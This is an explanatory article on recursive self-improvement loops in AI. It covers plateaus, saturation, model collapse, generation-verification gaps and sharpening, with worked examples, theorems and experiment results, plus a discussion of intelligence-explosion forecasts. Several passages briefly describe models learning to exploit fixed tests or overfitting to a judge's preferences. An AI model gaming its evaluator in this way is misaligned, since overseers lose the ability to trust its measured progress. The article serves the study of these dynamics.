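# Plateaus, saturation and overfitting in recursive self-improvement loops

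## What a self-improvement loop is and what it means for one to stall

A self-improvement loop is a repeated cycle in which an AI system produces solutions, something evaluates them, and the system changes based on which ones pass. Recursive self-improvement is the stronger case in which the changed system is also better at producing the next change. Researchers use these loops to train language models, refine the software around them and, increasingly, speed up AI research as a whole. Early rounds often bring gains. In later rounds, the gains may continue, level off, or appear only on the problems and with the evaluator that the loop itself used.

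The idea predates any system that could carry it out. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, imagined a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century (quoted in *Technological Singularity*). *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to work on "seed AI" from 2001 and 2007 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. There it meant growth in a system's capacity to improve, rather than in its performance at tasks. *STaR* (2022), one of the early loops built on a language model, trained a model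 on its own worked solutions that reached the right answer. Later that year, Huang and colleagues replaced the answer key with agreement among many sampled answers, as *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) recounts.

### One round, step by step

Suppose a language model attempts 1,000 maths problems, writing a solution to each that ends in a number. A checker compares the numbers with an answer key and keeps only the 400 solutions whose numbers match. The developers then train the model on those 400, adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that similar text becomes more probable. After this first round, the retrained model attempts the problems again and gets perhaps 480 right, and the developers train it on those solutions in the second round.

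The improver is the part of the loop that proposes changes. Here, it consists of the model that writes solutions and the training recipe. The verifier decides whether a solution is good. It can be an answer key, a proof checker, a set of unit tests, a vote among samples or a second model acting as judge.

The model wrote all 400 solutions itself and could already have produced any of them before training. Apart from the problems, the only outside input was 1,000 verdicts of right or wrong, each carrying at most one bit of information. Such input is called the external signal, and it can also take the form of new data, test results or human labels. If the model judges its own answers, the verdicts contain no external signal, and the loop depends on the generation–verification gap, which is how much better the model's answers become when its own judgement filters or reweights them. With ten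 attempts per problem instead of one, the model might solve 600 problems at least once, a pass@10 of 60 per cent, and the checker could then keep solutions to 600 different problems, up from 400.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes how these loops depend on a verifier: "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". It ranks the signals from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided self-assessment at the bottom, and finds that demonstrated improvement follows the ranking. Even an answer key is an imperfect substitute because it checks only the final answer. It accepts bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, and on yes-or-no questions it would accept random guesses half the time.

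Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, write a round as a formula:

$$A_{t+1} = R\big(A_t,\ F(P(A_t))\big)$$

$A_t$ is the whole system at round $t$. The function $P$ builds a candidate for the next version, $F$ evaluates the candidate and attaches the feedback, and $R$ decides what to retain. In the maths example, the answer key is part of $P$ because it selects the training material, while $F$ would be a separate test of the retrained model. A simple training loop may leave out $R$ and adopt the new weights whatever they score, so a bad round becomes the starting point for the next. If the loop includes $R$, the score $R$ uses is the development score. An audit uses tasks and a grader that played no part in $R$'s choice.

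### Three loops that change different things

The maths example is a weight loop, which changes the numbers inside the model. A harness loop leaves these weights alone and changes the prompts, tools, stored memory and code that turn a bare model into an agent that can carry out tasks. A research loop changes the process that builds the next model. AI systems, mostly working alongside human staff, write training code, run experiments, generate data or design chips, and the resulting model then helps to build its successor.

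The "self" in self-improvement is used loosely. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires a loop to run without continuous human supervision but allows outside verifiers and teacher models. In a research loop, a whole system of people, programs and computers improves itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accordingly treats the "self" as purely structural, meaning that the process feeds back into itself and no single program has to rewrite its own code.

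A limit on one of these loops does not necessarily limit another. A weight loop on a fixed set of 1,000 problems has only those problems to learn from, and a harness loop has to work with whatever a frozen model can do. People running a research loop can replace the problems, the verifier or the model, so when a training run levels off, they routinely stop it and start another. In principle, a research loop could also slow for lack of chips or ideas while every training run inside it still worked as intended.

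The evidence covers some kinds of self-improvement more than others. Of the papers that Chen and colleagues sorted, 393 concern systems that improve while in use, 340 concern training, 318 concern evaluators and only 139 concern automated research. Nearly all the papers study systems that improve against a fixed outside standard. The most advanced research loops are inside AI companies, and outsiders can see only what the companies publish about them.

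### Iteration and recursion

An optimising compiler translates source code into machine instructions and makes the resulting program run faster. It can work on itself, though this isn't recursion in the strict sense. When it compiles its own source code, it produces a faster compiler. When the faster compiler compiles the same source, it produces the same program again, because the second pass contains no optimisation that the first one lacked, so the loop improves once and then stops permanently. Yudkowsky used this case in *Sustained Strong Recursion* to explain why a process applied to itself can remain stuck at a bottleneck indefinitely when its output is flat or bounded.

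Current definitions differ on whether such a loop counts. Zhou and colleagues require a system to modify itself, keep the modification, and use the modified version both for later tasks and for producing further modifications. A compiler nearly meets this definition. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) reserves the term "recursive development" for changes to the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates. Yudkowsky's definition is stricter still because it requires the capacity to improve to grow.

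The strict sense has the advantage of being testable, using a swap test. The maths model as it stood after round one and the model as it stood after round five each write solutions to the same problems on the same computing budget. Each set of solutions is then used to train a fresh copy of the original model. If the copy that learned from the round-five model does better in an audit, the improver has improved. A rising score across five rounds does not show this, because a fixed improver applied five times can also produce one.

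Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the criteria or the mechanism of improvement also change and no external evaluator stays fixed. A system can be recursive in Yudkowsky's sense and still bounded in theirs. For example, a coding agent might become steadily better at rewriting itself while the same set of tests judged every version.

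In research loops, AI may do a growing share of AI development, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this does not by itself demonstrate a recursive process. One has to show that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

### Ways to stall

Suppose the maths model's score stops rising at 620 out of 1,000, and its score on fresh problems of the same difficulty stops rising too. This is a plateau, a stretch of rounds in which true performance no longer rises measurably. The term doesn't imply a particular cause or duration.

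One possible cause is that the model never produces a correct solution to the remaining 380 problems, so nothing that would help with them enters the training set. The system has then saturated, meaning that this loop can't improve the model further, though a larger model or some easier stepping-stone problems might still help. A test can also saturate. If a model answers 990 problems correctly and errors in the answer key account for the other ten, its score can't rise any further, although the model may still be improving.

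A loop that overfits appears to be succeeding when judged by its own score. The score on the loop's own problems climbs from 620 to 900 while the score on fresh problems stays the same. A loop can also overfit to a judge. If a model acting as judge gives high marks to long, confident solutions, training will produce long, confident solutions, and an independent grader will find no improvement in the mathematics.

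Model collapse can occur when the filter is missing and developers train each version on everything the previous version wrote, including its errors. Over successive rounds, unusual solution methods drop out of the data and mistakes build up, so the model loses variety and accuracy. Regression means any fall in true performance from one round to the next. It can occur in a skill other than the one being trained. For example, a round could help the model solve 20 more maths problems but make its French worse.

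### What shrinking gains imply

Gains that shrink each round are, on their own, weak evidence that a loop is nearing a ceiling. Three hypothetical loops could each gain 10 points in round one and then slow down in different ways. In the first, each gain is half the previous one (10, 5, 2.5). In the second, each gain is nine-tenths of the previous one (10, 9, 8.1). In the third, each gain is 10 divided by the round number (10, 5, 3.33).

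When each gain is a fixed fraction $r$ of the one before, and $r$ is below 1, the total approaches the first gain divided by $1 - r$. That limit is 10/0.5 = 20 for the halving loop and 10/0.1 = 100 for the nine-tenths loop. The divided loop's total grows without limit. Rounds three and four together add more than 5 points, as do rounds five to eight, rounds nine to sixteen, and every later block twice as long as the one before.

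| Rounds completed | Halving loop, total | Nine-tenths loop, total | Divided loop, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 27.1 | 18.3 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 65.1 | 29.3 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 100.0 | 51.9 |
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 100.0 | 74.9 |
| Limit | 20 | 100 | none |

The divided loop has no ceiling, but it does not overtake the nine-tenths loop until round 12,367, and each doubling of the number of rounds adds only about 7 points. The loops are also hard to tell apart early on. The halving and divided loops have identical totals after two rounds and differ by 0.8 points after three. On a test of 1,000 problems of which a model solves about half, the standard error from the choice of problems alone is about 1.6 points, so three rounds are not enough to distinguish a loop that is nearly finished from one that has no limit.

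Whether progress appears to slow can also depend on the scale. When a test score rises from 80 to 90, 95 and 97.5 per cent, each gain is half the last, and the score is nearing its maximum. But the error rate falls from 20 to 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent, halving each time with no slowdown. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes a similar point about chess programs. Their Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so the odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially.

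### Rounds and months

So far we have measured progress per round, but most people care about progress per month, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose the halving loop's first round takes eight months, the second two months and the third half a month. The gains are 10, 5 and 2.5 points, so monthly progress doubles each round, from 1.25 to 2.5 to 5 points, even though the gain per round halves. If round times kept falling by the same factor, the monthly rate would keep doubling until the loop reached its ceiling of 20 points, in under eleven months. Progress per month can therefore accelerate even when a loop is close to its ceiling. Monthly progress can also fall while gains per round grow. For example, gains of 10, 12 and 14.4 points from rounds of one, two and four months give monthly progress of 10, 6 and 3.6 points.

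*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time one trip around the loop takes the generation time. Its main theorem is that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the gains add up without limit and the generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite total. According to the essay, generation times are highly unlikely to fall arbitrarily close to zero. In the example just given, if no round could take less than half a month, monthly progress would peak in round three and halve every round after that.

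### Why forecasts of AI progress turn on this

In a post of 1 December 2008, summarised in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky argued that a process good at developing other processes should either flatline or take off once it is turned on itself, and that progress at a human pace was extremely unlikely. In the discussion on the blog Overcoming Bias, a commenter objected that research confined to one domain brings logarithmic returns, so constant progress requires exponentially growing resources. The divided loop behaves this way, and it neither flatlines nor takes off. The economist Robin Hanson objected that economies already contain many factors that speed one another up, and that together these usually produce ordinary exponential growth. He argued that a take-off would need a loop much stronger than the effects that damp it.

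The disagreement has since moved from thought experiments to the AI industry. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that models have become central to their own development but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential, because people can direct only so many agents at once and automated research works best on narrow targets measured by a single number. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is a couple of months away, and that AI at least equal to the best experts in every field will follow by 2030 or sooner. Patel and *Lossy self-improvement* agree that AI already helps but differ on how much of each gain carries over into the next.

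*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses that carry-over as a reproduction number, by analogy with an epidemic. When the number is above 1, an improvement in AI's research ability raises research productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. The fraction $r$ in the imaginary loops is a crude stand-in for this number, and it shows how sensitive a forecast can be. If the first gain is 10 points, loops with fractions of 0.9, 0.99 and 1 gain 9, 9.9 and 10 points in the second round, but the first levels off at a total of 100 points, the second at 1,000, and the third grows without limit.

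## What the mathematics of training loops predicts

The fraction $r$ in the imaginary loops was arbitrary. For weight loops, several theorems derive the gain or loss in each round from how the training works. Some predict collapse and others a plateau, mostly because they make different assumptions about what enters the loop. These theorems don't apply to research loops, which economists describe with growth models instead.

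### Loops without a filter

In round one of a loop that learns a single bell curve, a developer draws $n$ numbers from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ and fits a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood. This fit uses the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. In round two, the developer discards the old numbers, draws $n$ new ones from the fitted distribution and fits again.

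The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. Measured from the true mean, that average would be $\sigma^2$ in expectation. But the sample mean sits in the middle of whatever numbers happened to come up, and its own squared distance from the true mean averages $\sigma^2/n$. The fit misses exactly this amount:

$$E[\hat\sigma^2] = \sigma^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{n} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2$$

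After $k$ rounds, the expected variance is $(1 - 1/n)^k$ of the original. With $n = 100$, about 37 per cent remains after 100 rounds and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. With $n = 10,000$, 99 per cent remains after 100 rounds.

Most runs end with less variance than this average, because a few end with much more and pull it up. With $n = 100$, the median run keeps about 13 per cent of its variance after 100 rounds. Statisticians usually correct the bias by dividing by $n - 1$ instead of $n$. This holds the expected variance at its starting value, but the median run still shrinks to about 36 per cent because random errors multiply from round to round, so a variance that falls by half and then rises by half ends at three-quarters of its starting value.

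Text loses unusual solution methods in a similar way. If one answer in a hundred uses such a method, a sample of 100 answers will contain no example of it 37 per cent of the time. A model that closely fits a sample without the method stops using it, and later rounds cannot recover it.

The result depends on a fixed sample size and on discarding the earlier data. If the developer started with 100 numbers and doubled the sample every round, the expected variance would level off at about 98 per cent of its original value.

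### When the external signal runs out

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, extends this reasoning to any model that learns by matching a distribution of text or images. Each new model learns from the mixture

$$P'_t = \alpha_t P + (1 - \alpha_t)\,Q_t$$

where $P$ is the distribution of real data, $Q_t$ is the current model's output and $\alpha_t$ is the share of external signal in round $t$. If $\alpha_t$ is zero and the sample is infinite, a perfect fit reproduces the old model and the loop does nothing. With a finite sample and a model flexible enough to fit it closely, expected entropy (a measure of how varied the output is) falls, as the variance did for the bell curve.

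The average output also wanders. Every round adds some random error, and real data pull the average back towards the truth. Zenil proves that as the share of real data, $\alpha_t$, tends to zero, this pull vanishes and the errors accumulate like a random walk. If the share instead stays fixed at $\alpha$, Zenil's equation for the mean implies that the variance of the average is capped at $1/(2\alpha - \alpha^2)$ times what a single round adds, which is about 5 times for a share of 10 per cent and 50 times for a share of 1 per cent.

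The theorem's key assumption, that the external share tends to zero, is too weak to guarantee collapse. Suppose the model fits every mixture perfectly, so that an external share of $\alpha_t$ in round $t$ removes a fraction $\alpha_t$ of the remaining distance to the real data. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the distance left after $t$ rounds is $1/(t+1)$ of the original, so the model converges on the real data even though the external share vanishes. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the distance never falls below half of the original. In this noiseless case, the model converges on the real data only if the sum of the shares grows without limit.

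If every round adds the same amount of random error, the loop with external-data shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on still drifts, but its variance grows about a third as fast as it would with no external data. If the sample size also grows in proportion to the round number, the drift stays bounded.

The theorem doesn't apply to many real loops because they receive external signal. Zenil counts as external signal anything whose correctness doesn't depend on the model's own distribution, including simulator outcomes, environment feedback and outputs validated by an external verifier. The theorem therefore excludes the maths loop with an answer key, as well as loops that use unit tests, proof checkers or the fixed rules of a board game. It does cover a model that repeatedly imitates its own unfiltered text and a group of models that imitate one another. Such a group may lose variety more slowly,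 but it is still closed.

Zenil nevertheless draws a conclusion about the intelligence explosion, arguing that as a system improves itself with less and less human input, its external signal tends to zero. This is doubtful, because a system can get outside information from a compiler or a laboratory robot without any human involvement. Zenil replies that no perfect verifier exists for open-ended language or reasoning, that learned judges decay along with the models they judge, and that models learn to exploit simple fixed tests. These are reasonable practical worries, but they don't follow from the theorems, and a verifier can be useful without being perfect.

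The paper also uses the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory by which a copy of a copy can't contain more information about the original than the first copy did. The inequality applies only if nothing else enters the chain of copies, so it stops applying if the loop includes even one check against an answer key.

### Keeping the old data

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes two main remedies for collapse: mixing in real data every round and keeping the data from earlier rounds. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues worked out exactly what keeping the old data does in linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs.

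In round one, the model estimates $d$ weights from $T$ real data points whose labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$. It then produces $T$ new labels for the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same size, and the next model learns from these. The error of the first model, which has seen only real data, is

$$C = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T - d - 1}$$

Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved that if each round's data replace the last, the error after $n$ rounds is $nC$. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that if all data accumulate, it is

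$$C\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2}\right) \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,C$$

Round $i$'s data make up $1/i$ of the collection when they are added, so their noise moves the weights only $1/i$ as much as it would alone. Squaring gives terms of $1/i^2$, which have a finite sum. A third scheme discards the old data but generates a larger synthetic set each round, to match the size of the accumulated one. Its terms are $1/i$, whose sum grows without bound, like a logarithm.

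| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace with ever larger synthetic sets | Keep all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100.00 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000.00 | 7.49 | 1.64 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

The figures are test errors in multiples of $C$. Keeping all the data limits the error to 64 per cent above the first model's. The error stays bounded even though the share of real data in the collection is $1/n$, which tends to zero. This doesn't contradict Zenil's equations, because they describe a loop where the synthetic data always comes from the newest model, whereas here it comes from every model so far.

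Bounded error is still a modest result, because the error rises every round and nothing in this loop could make it fall. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) similarly reports that models trained on accumulated synthetic data end up worse than a model trained on real data alone. The theorem also assumes that the true relationship is linear, that the noise is independent from round to round and that the original data stays in the collection. Neural networks don't satisfy the linearity assumption. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained them on accumulated data, the language models' error held steady but the image models' error rose slowly.

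### What a filter adds

An unfiltered loop can at best preserve what the model knows. A filter can improve on it, by an amount that depends on the generation–verification gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, write the gap for a generator $f$ and a verifier $g$ as

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

where $J$ is the true average score and $f_g$ is the filtered or reweighted output. In self-improvement, one model plays both parts.

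Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in 40 per cent of attempts and, when judging its own answers, accepts 80 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers it accepts 32 right and 18 wrong, so 64 per cent of the accepted answers are right, and the gap is 24 points above the original 40 per cent. If it accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each problem by the largest improvement possible. Here that is 24 points out of 60, or 40 per cent. This is useful because a model that already scores 99 per cent can gain only one point, however good its judge is.

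Training then has to move the improvement into the weights. If the new model's score falls short of the filtered answers' score by at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$J(f_{t+1}) - J(f_t) \ge \text{gap}(f_t) - \varepsilon$$

A round improves the model if the model's answers vary in quality, the judge's preferences carry information about that quality, and training reproduces the filtered answers faithfully. Even a judge that is far from perfect produces a positive gap if, on every problem, its weights correlate positively with correctness among the answers the model writes.

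That last qualification matters over several rounds because each round changes which answers the model writes. If the judge in the example made independent mistakes each time, the odds of a right answer would multiply by 8/3 per round, and accuracy would go from 40 to 64, 83 and 93 per cent, approaching 100. But if the judge is consistent and always accepts the same wrong answers, then after round one the model writes only answers that the judge accepts. The filter removes nothing, so the gap is zero and accuracy stays at 64 per cent.

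Real judges fall between these cases. Song and colleagues found that the gap fell to zero within a few rounds, at a rate that didn't depend on the model's capacity. This looks more like the case of the consistent judge. They also warn against inferring the gap from a rising test score, because a new model can beat the filtered answers just by learning the output format that the test requires.

### Sharpening

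Agreement among the model's own answers is the judge that needs the fewest resources. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Audrey Huang and colleagues (2025) analyse self-improvement as "sharpening", in which a model moves probability towards outputs it can already rate as better. Majority voting is a simple example.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 40 per cent of the time and each of two wrong answers 30 per cent of the time. In each round the model answers twice, and training keeps the answer only if both attempts agree. Two attempts agree on the right answer with probability 0.16 and on each wrong answer with probability 0.09, so the right answer makes up 0.16/0.34, or 47 per cent, of the training data. If the new model reproduces those proportions, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one.

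| Rounds completed | Right answer leads (40, 30, 30) | Wrong answer leads (right answer 30, wrong answers 40 and 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 47% | 26% |
| 2 | 61% | 19% |
| 3 | 83% | 8% |
| 4 | 98% | 1% |

The table gives the probability of the right answer. A larger vote reaches the same result faster because the leading answer wins more often. Over a set of problems, single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) rises to a ceiling, which is the share of problems on which the right answer led at the start. Suppose the right answer led on 620 problems out of 1,000, and ten attempts would have solved 800 at least once (pass@10). After sharpening, all ten attempts at a problem are the same, so pass@10 falls from 800 problems to 620, equal to pass@1.

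This prediction assumes that frequent answers tend to be right. If they don't, sharpening entrenches errors. It also assumes that problems don't affect one another, which is false in real training because the model uses the same weights for all of them. A technique the model learns on one problem might change its most frequent answer to another from wrong to right, or from right to wrong.

Sharpening ends in the kind of low-entropy state that Zenil calls degenerate, but it also reaches perfect accuracy on problems where the right answer was the model's most likely answer at the start. Entropy measures variety, which doesn't count towards a maths score. The loss of variety matters if training later uses a better verifier, because a model that always gives the same answer to a given problem leaves the verifier no alternatives to select from.

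The same distinction affects a measure that Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, propose for deciding when to stop a loop. They fit a small language model to one round's data and check how much worse it predicts the next round's. If the small model fits exactly, this "learnable information gain" equals

$$D_{\text{KL}}(D_t \,\|\, D_{t-1}) + H(D_t) - H(D_{t-1})$$

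The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far round $t$'s data $D_t$ differ from the previous round's, and $H$ is entropy. In a 15-round run in which majority voting supplied the answer key, the gain reached zero in round three, accuracy on held-out problems peaked in round four and the decline began in round nine. This is encouraging for the gain's use as an early warning, but the gain rises with novelty and falls with narrowing, even when the narrowing is towards the right answer. In the example above, a jump straight from 40 per cent to certainty on the right answer would give a gain of about −0.25 bits, although accuracy would have more than doubled.

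### How the gap closes

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2026) model the course of such training through the gap between a solver, meaning the model when it answers, and a verifier, meaning the model when it selects among answers. The simplest equations of this type use $s$ for the solver's accuracy and $v$ for the accuracy of the answers that the verifier selects:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = a\,(v - s), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = b\,(v - s)$$

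The solver learns from the selected answers at a rate proportional to the gap, and $b$ describes how far the verifier improves as a side effect. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap shrinks exponentially at the rate $a - b$, provided $a$ is larger than $b$. The solver's accuracy then approaches

$$s_\infty = s_0 + \frac{a}{a - b}\,(v_0 - s_0)$$

In the earlier example, the solver starts at 40 per cent and the selected answers at 64. If the verifier doesn't change, the solver levels off at 64 per cent. If the verifier improves a quarter as fast as the solver, the solver levels off at 72 per cent. If the verifier instead deteriorates a quarter as fast as the solver improves, the solver levels off at about 59 per cent. In each case the gain per round is a fixed fraction of the one before, as in the halving loop, but here the fraction follows from two rates that an experimenter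 could in principle measure.

The ceiling exists only if $a$ is larger than $b$. If answering and judging improved equally fast, the gap would never close, and accuracy would climb steadily until it reached the top of the scale. The equations don't determine which case applies, and there is no particular reason for $a$ and $b$ to stay constant from one round to the next. Song and colleagues observed the gap closing rapidly, which suggests that judging usually improves more slowly than answering, at least in models that grade themselves.

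### Finite samples and a ceiling

An answer key has no such lag because it doesn't depend on the model. With unlimited data, one perfect round of training would be enough, because a model that reproduced only the correct solutions would never be wrong. Real loops need many rounds and still fall short of perfect accuracy. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the limited number of solutions each round supplies.

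Their theory describes a loop like the maths example, with $n$ questions per round and one attempt at each. If the current accuracy is $x$, about $nx$ solutions survive, and the next model is the maximum-likelihood fit to them. Leaving out a small correction for chance, the next model's accuracy is, with high probability, at least

$$F(x) \approx 1 - \gamma - \frac{k}{\sqrt{n x}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the share of questions on which the model's success rate falls far below its average, and $k$ depends on the number of models training could choose from and on how evenly the model's successes are spread. The last term is the penalty for a finite sample. A better model gets more solutions accepted, which shrinks the penalty and makes the next model better again.

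If $\gamma = 0$ and $k/\sqrt{n} = 0.2$, a model that starts at 10 per cent accuracy has guaranteed accuracies of 37, 67, 76 and 77 per cent after successive rounds, levelling off at just over 77. The gains shrink because the amount of training data, $nx$, can't exceed $n$. Going from 10 to 40 per cent accuracy quadruples the data, but going from 80 to 100 adds only a quarter. A model that starts below 4.4 per cent gets too few solutions for the guarantee to rise, and the formula allows accuracy to fall if a model starts above 77 per cent. With four times as many questions per round, the range of starting accuracies from which improvement is guaranteed widens to between 1 and 89 per cent.

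Making several attempts per question also helps, partly because it increases the share of solutions that come from hard questions. If half the questions have a success rate of 90 per cent and the other half 10 per cent, single attempts produce nine easy solutions for every hard one. With 16 attempts and only the first success kept, each hard question yields a solution 81 per cent of the time, so the two halves contribute almost equally.

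Liu and colleagues tested the predictions on six models over three rounds. The table gives results for the smallest and largest models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on easy questions from DeepMind Mathematics, a larger collection.

| Model and test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 3.0% | 3.6% | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | 38.6% | 41.5% | 43.1% | 43.8% |
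| Llama-3.2-1B, DeepMind Mathematics | 18.9% | 35.2% | 36.4% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, DeepMind Mathematics | 97.9% | 95.7% | 96.2% | 96.7% |

Both models improved when the questions were moderately difficult for them, and got worse when the questions were much too hard or already easy. Sample size also mattered. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on GSM8K fell from 27.5 to 23.5 per cent with 600 questions per round, but rose to 30.7 per cent with 2,400, and to 32.9 per cent with 2,400 questions and 16 attempts at each. These results fit the theory well, but three rounds are too few to locate a ceiling.

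The theorem gives only a lower bound on performance, so the model may still be improving after the guarantee stops rising. It also assumes a finite and fairly small set of candidate models. If the set included every possible setting of a billion 16-bit weights, the formula would require hundreds of billions of questions per round before it guaranteed anything. Liu and colleagues respond that training explores only a small neighbourhood of the starting model, and that stronger models need fewer effective dimensions to adapt. This is plausible, but it means the theory predicts the shape of the curve much better than the height of the plateau.

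### From easy problems to hard ones

Liu and colleagues study when training on easier problems helps a model solve harder ones. They compare two schedules with the same budget. The staged schedule spends each round on a single difficulty level, from the easiest to the hardest, while the mixed schedule draws evenly from all levels in every round. They prove a better guarantee for the staged schedule when the starting model is good enough, the number of questions per round exceeds a critical value, and the steps in difficulty are moderate. If the steps are tiny, the two schedules hardly differ, and if they are too large, a model that succeeds on one level still finds too few solutions on the next.

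Experimental results mostly matched the predictions. On synthetic shortest-path puzzles, staging usually began to help at between 2,000 and 3,000 questions per round. The researchers also varied how strictly the schedule separated the levels for ten types of problem from DeepMind Mathematics. In nine of the ten, a partly mixed schedule beat a fully staged one. The largest gain over the even mixture was 17 points. On one type, finding the nearest integer root, full staging was almost 7 points worse than the mixture. The researchers left out types with little separation between levels or little response to the schedule.

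This result depends on an assumption that is stronger than it looks, that the ratio of success rates between neighbouring levels stays within fixed limits throughout training. Suppose those limits allow success on the easiest level to be at most 1.3 times success on the next. Then a model that reaches 90 per cent on the easiest level must score at least 69 per cent on the next one. The theory therefore assumes that learning transfers from easy problems to hard ones. If a model learned tricks that worked only on the easy problems, the ratio would go outside its limits and the guarantee would no longer apply.

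### Conditions for a closed system

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind argues that to keep improving, a closed system needs informative feedback, broad coverage of experience and sufficient capacity. The argument is conceptual and gives no rates or sample sizes, so it can't predict how many rounds a loop will keep improving.

Capacity is the easiest condition to meet, because developers can train a larger model. Feedback has to stay informative about the skill people want, including on answers that earlier versions of the model never wrote. A proof checker does this for the correctness of formal proofs, whereas a consistent but mistaken judge stops being informative after a single round. Coverage is harder, because the system has to generate its own experience and the loop tends to narrow it. Finite sampling loses rare methods, sharpening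 removes minority answers, and an answer key for 1,000 problems cannot be used to grade any others. To keep improving, a closed loop therefore needs a way to produce new problems that are neither trivial nor out of reach, and a verifier that can grade them.

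## Experiments that train a model on its own answers

In the simplest training experiments, people supply the problems or prompts and the model supplies the answers. Researchers then train the model either on everything it writes or only on the answers that match a known solution. Training on all the answers has mostly made models worse, while training on the matching ones usually makes them better for a round or two and then stops helping.

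### Training on everything the model writes

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) reported the experiment that made model collapse widely known. The researchers trained OPT-125m, a small language model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles. They then used the trained model to generate a dataset as large as the original, trained the next copy on it, and continued this cycle for nine rounds. By the end, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in every round, the model degraded much less.

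The main runs discarded the real data after the first round, and the linear theory predicts that error grows with every round in that case. Developers have no obvious reason to discard it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that language models held steady when the original data stayed in the collection, and they found no collapse in diffusion models that generate molecules either. According to later analyses, summarised in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes an experiment by Briesch and colleagues with logical expressions, whose correctness a program can check. The share of synthetic data was the best predictor of collapse in that experiment.

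Some of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that researchers use this or a similar term for at least four phenomena: test error that grows without bound, output that shrinks to one or a few types, output that becomes uniform, and errors from earlier models that later models amplify. A loop can show one of these without the others.

### Why published results conflict

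OPT-125m is tiny by current standards, so its collapse is little evidence about stronger models. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) point out that the optimistic and pessimistic papers differed in several respects at once. Papers reporting improvement typically used capable models, carefully designed prompts or filters, and tests of performance on useful tasks. Papers reporting collapse usually used small models and undirected text, and measured perplexity (how badly a model predicts a given text). Nakamura and colleagues therefore combined capable models with undirected text and measured both task performance and perplexity.

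The experiments used two OLMo-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion weights. In each round, the model generated a billion tokens (words or parts of words), starting from either an empty prompt or 3 or 64 tokens of real text, and was then trained on that output. The table gives the average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model and prompt | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
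| 7B, empty prompt | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7B, 64 tokens of real text | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| 13B, empty prompt | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
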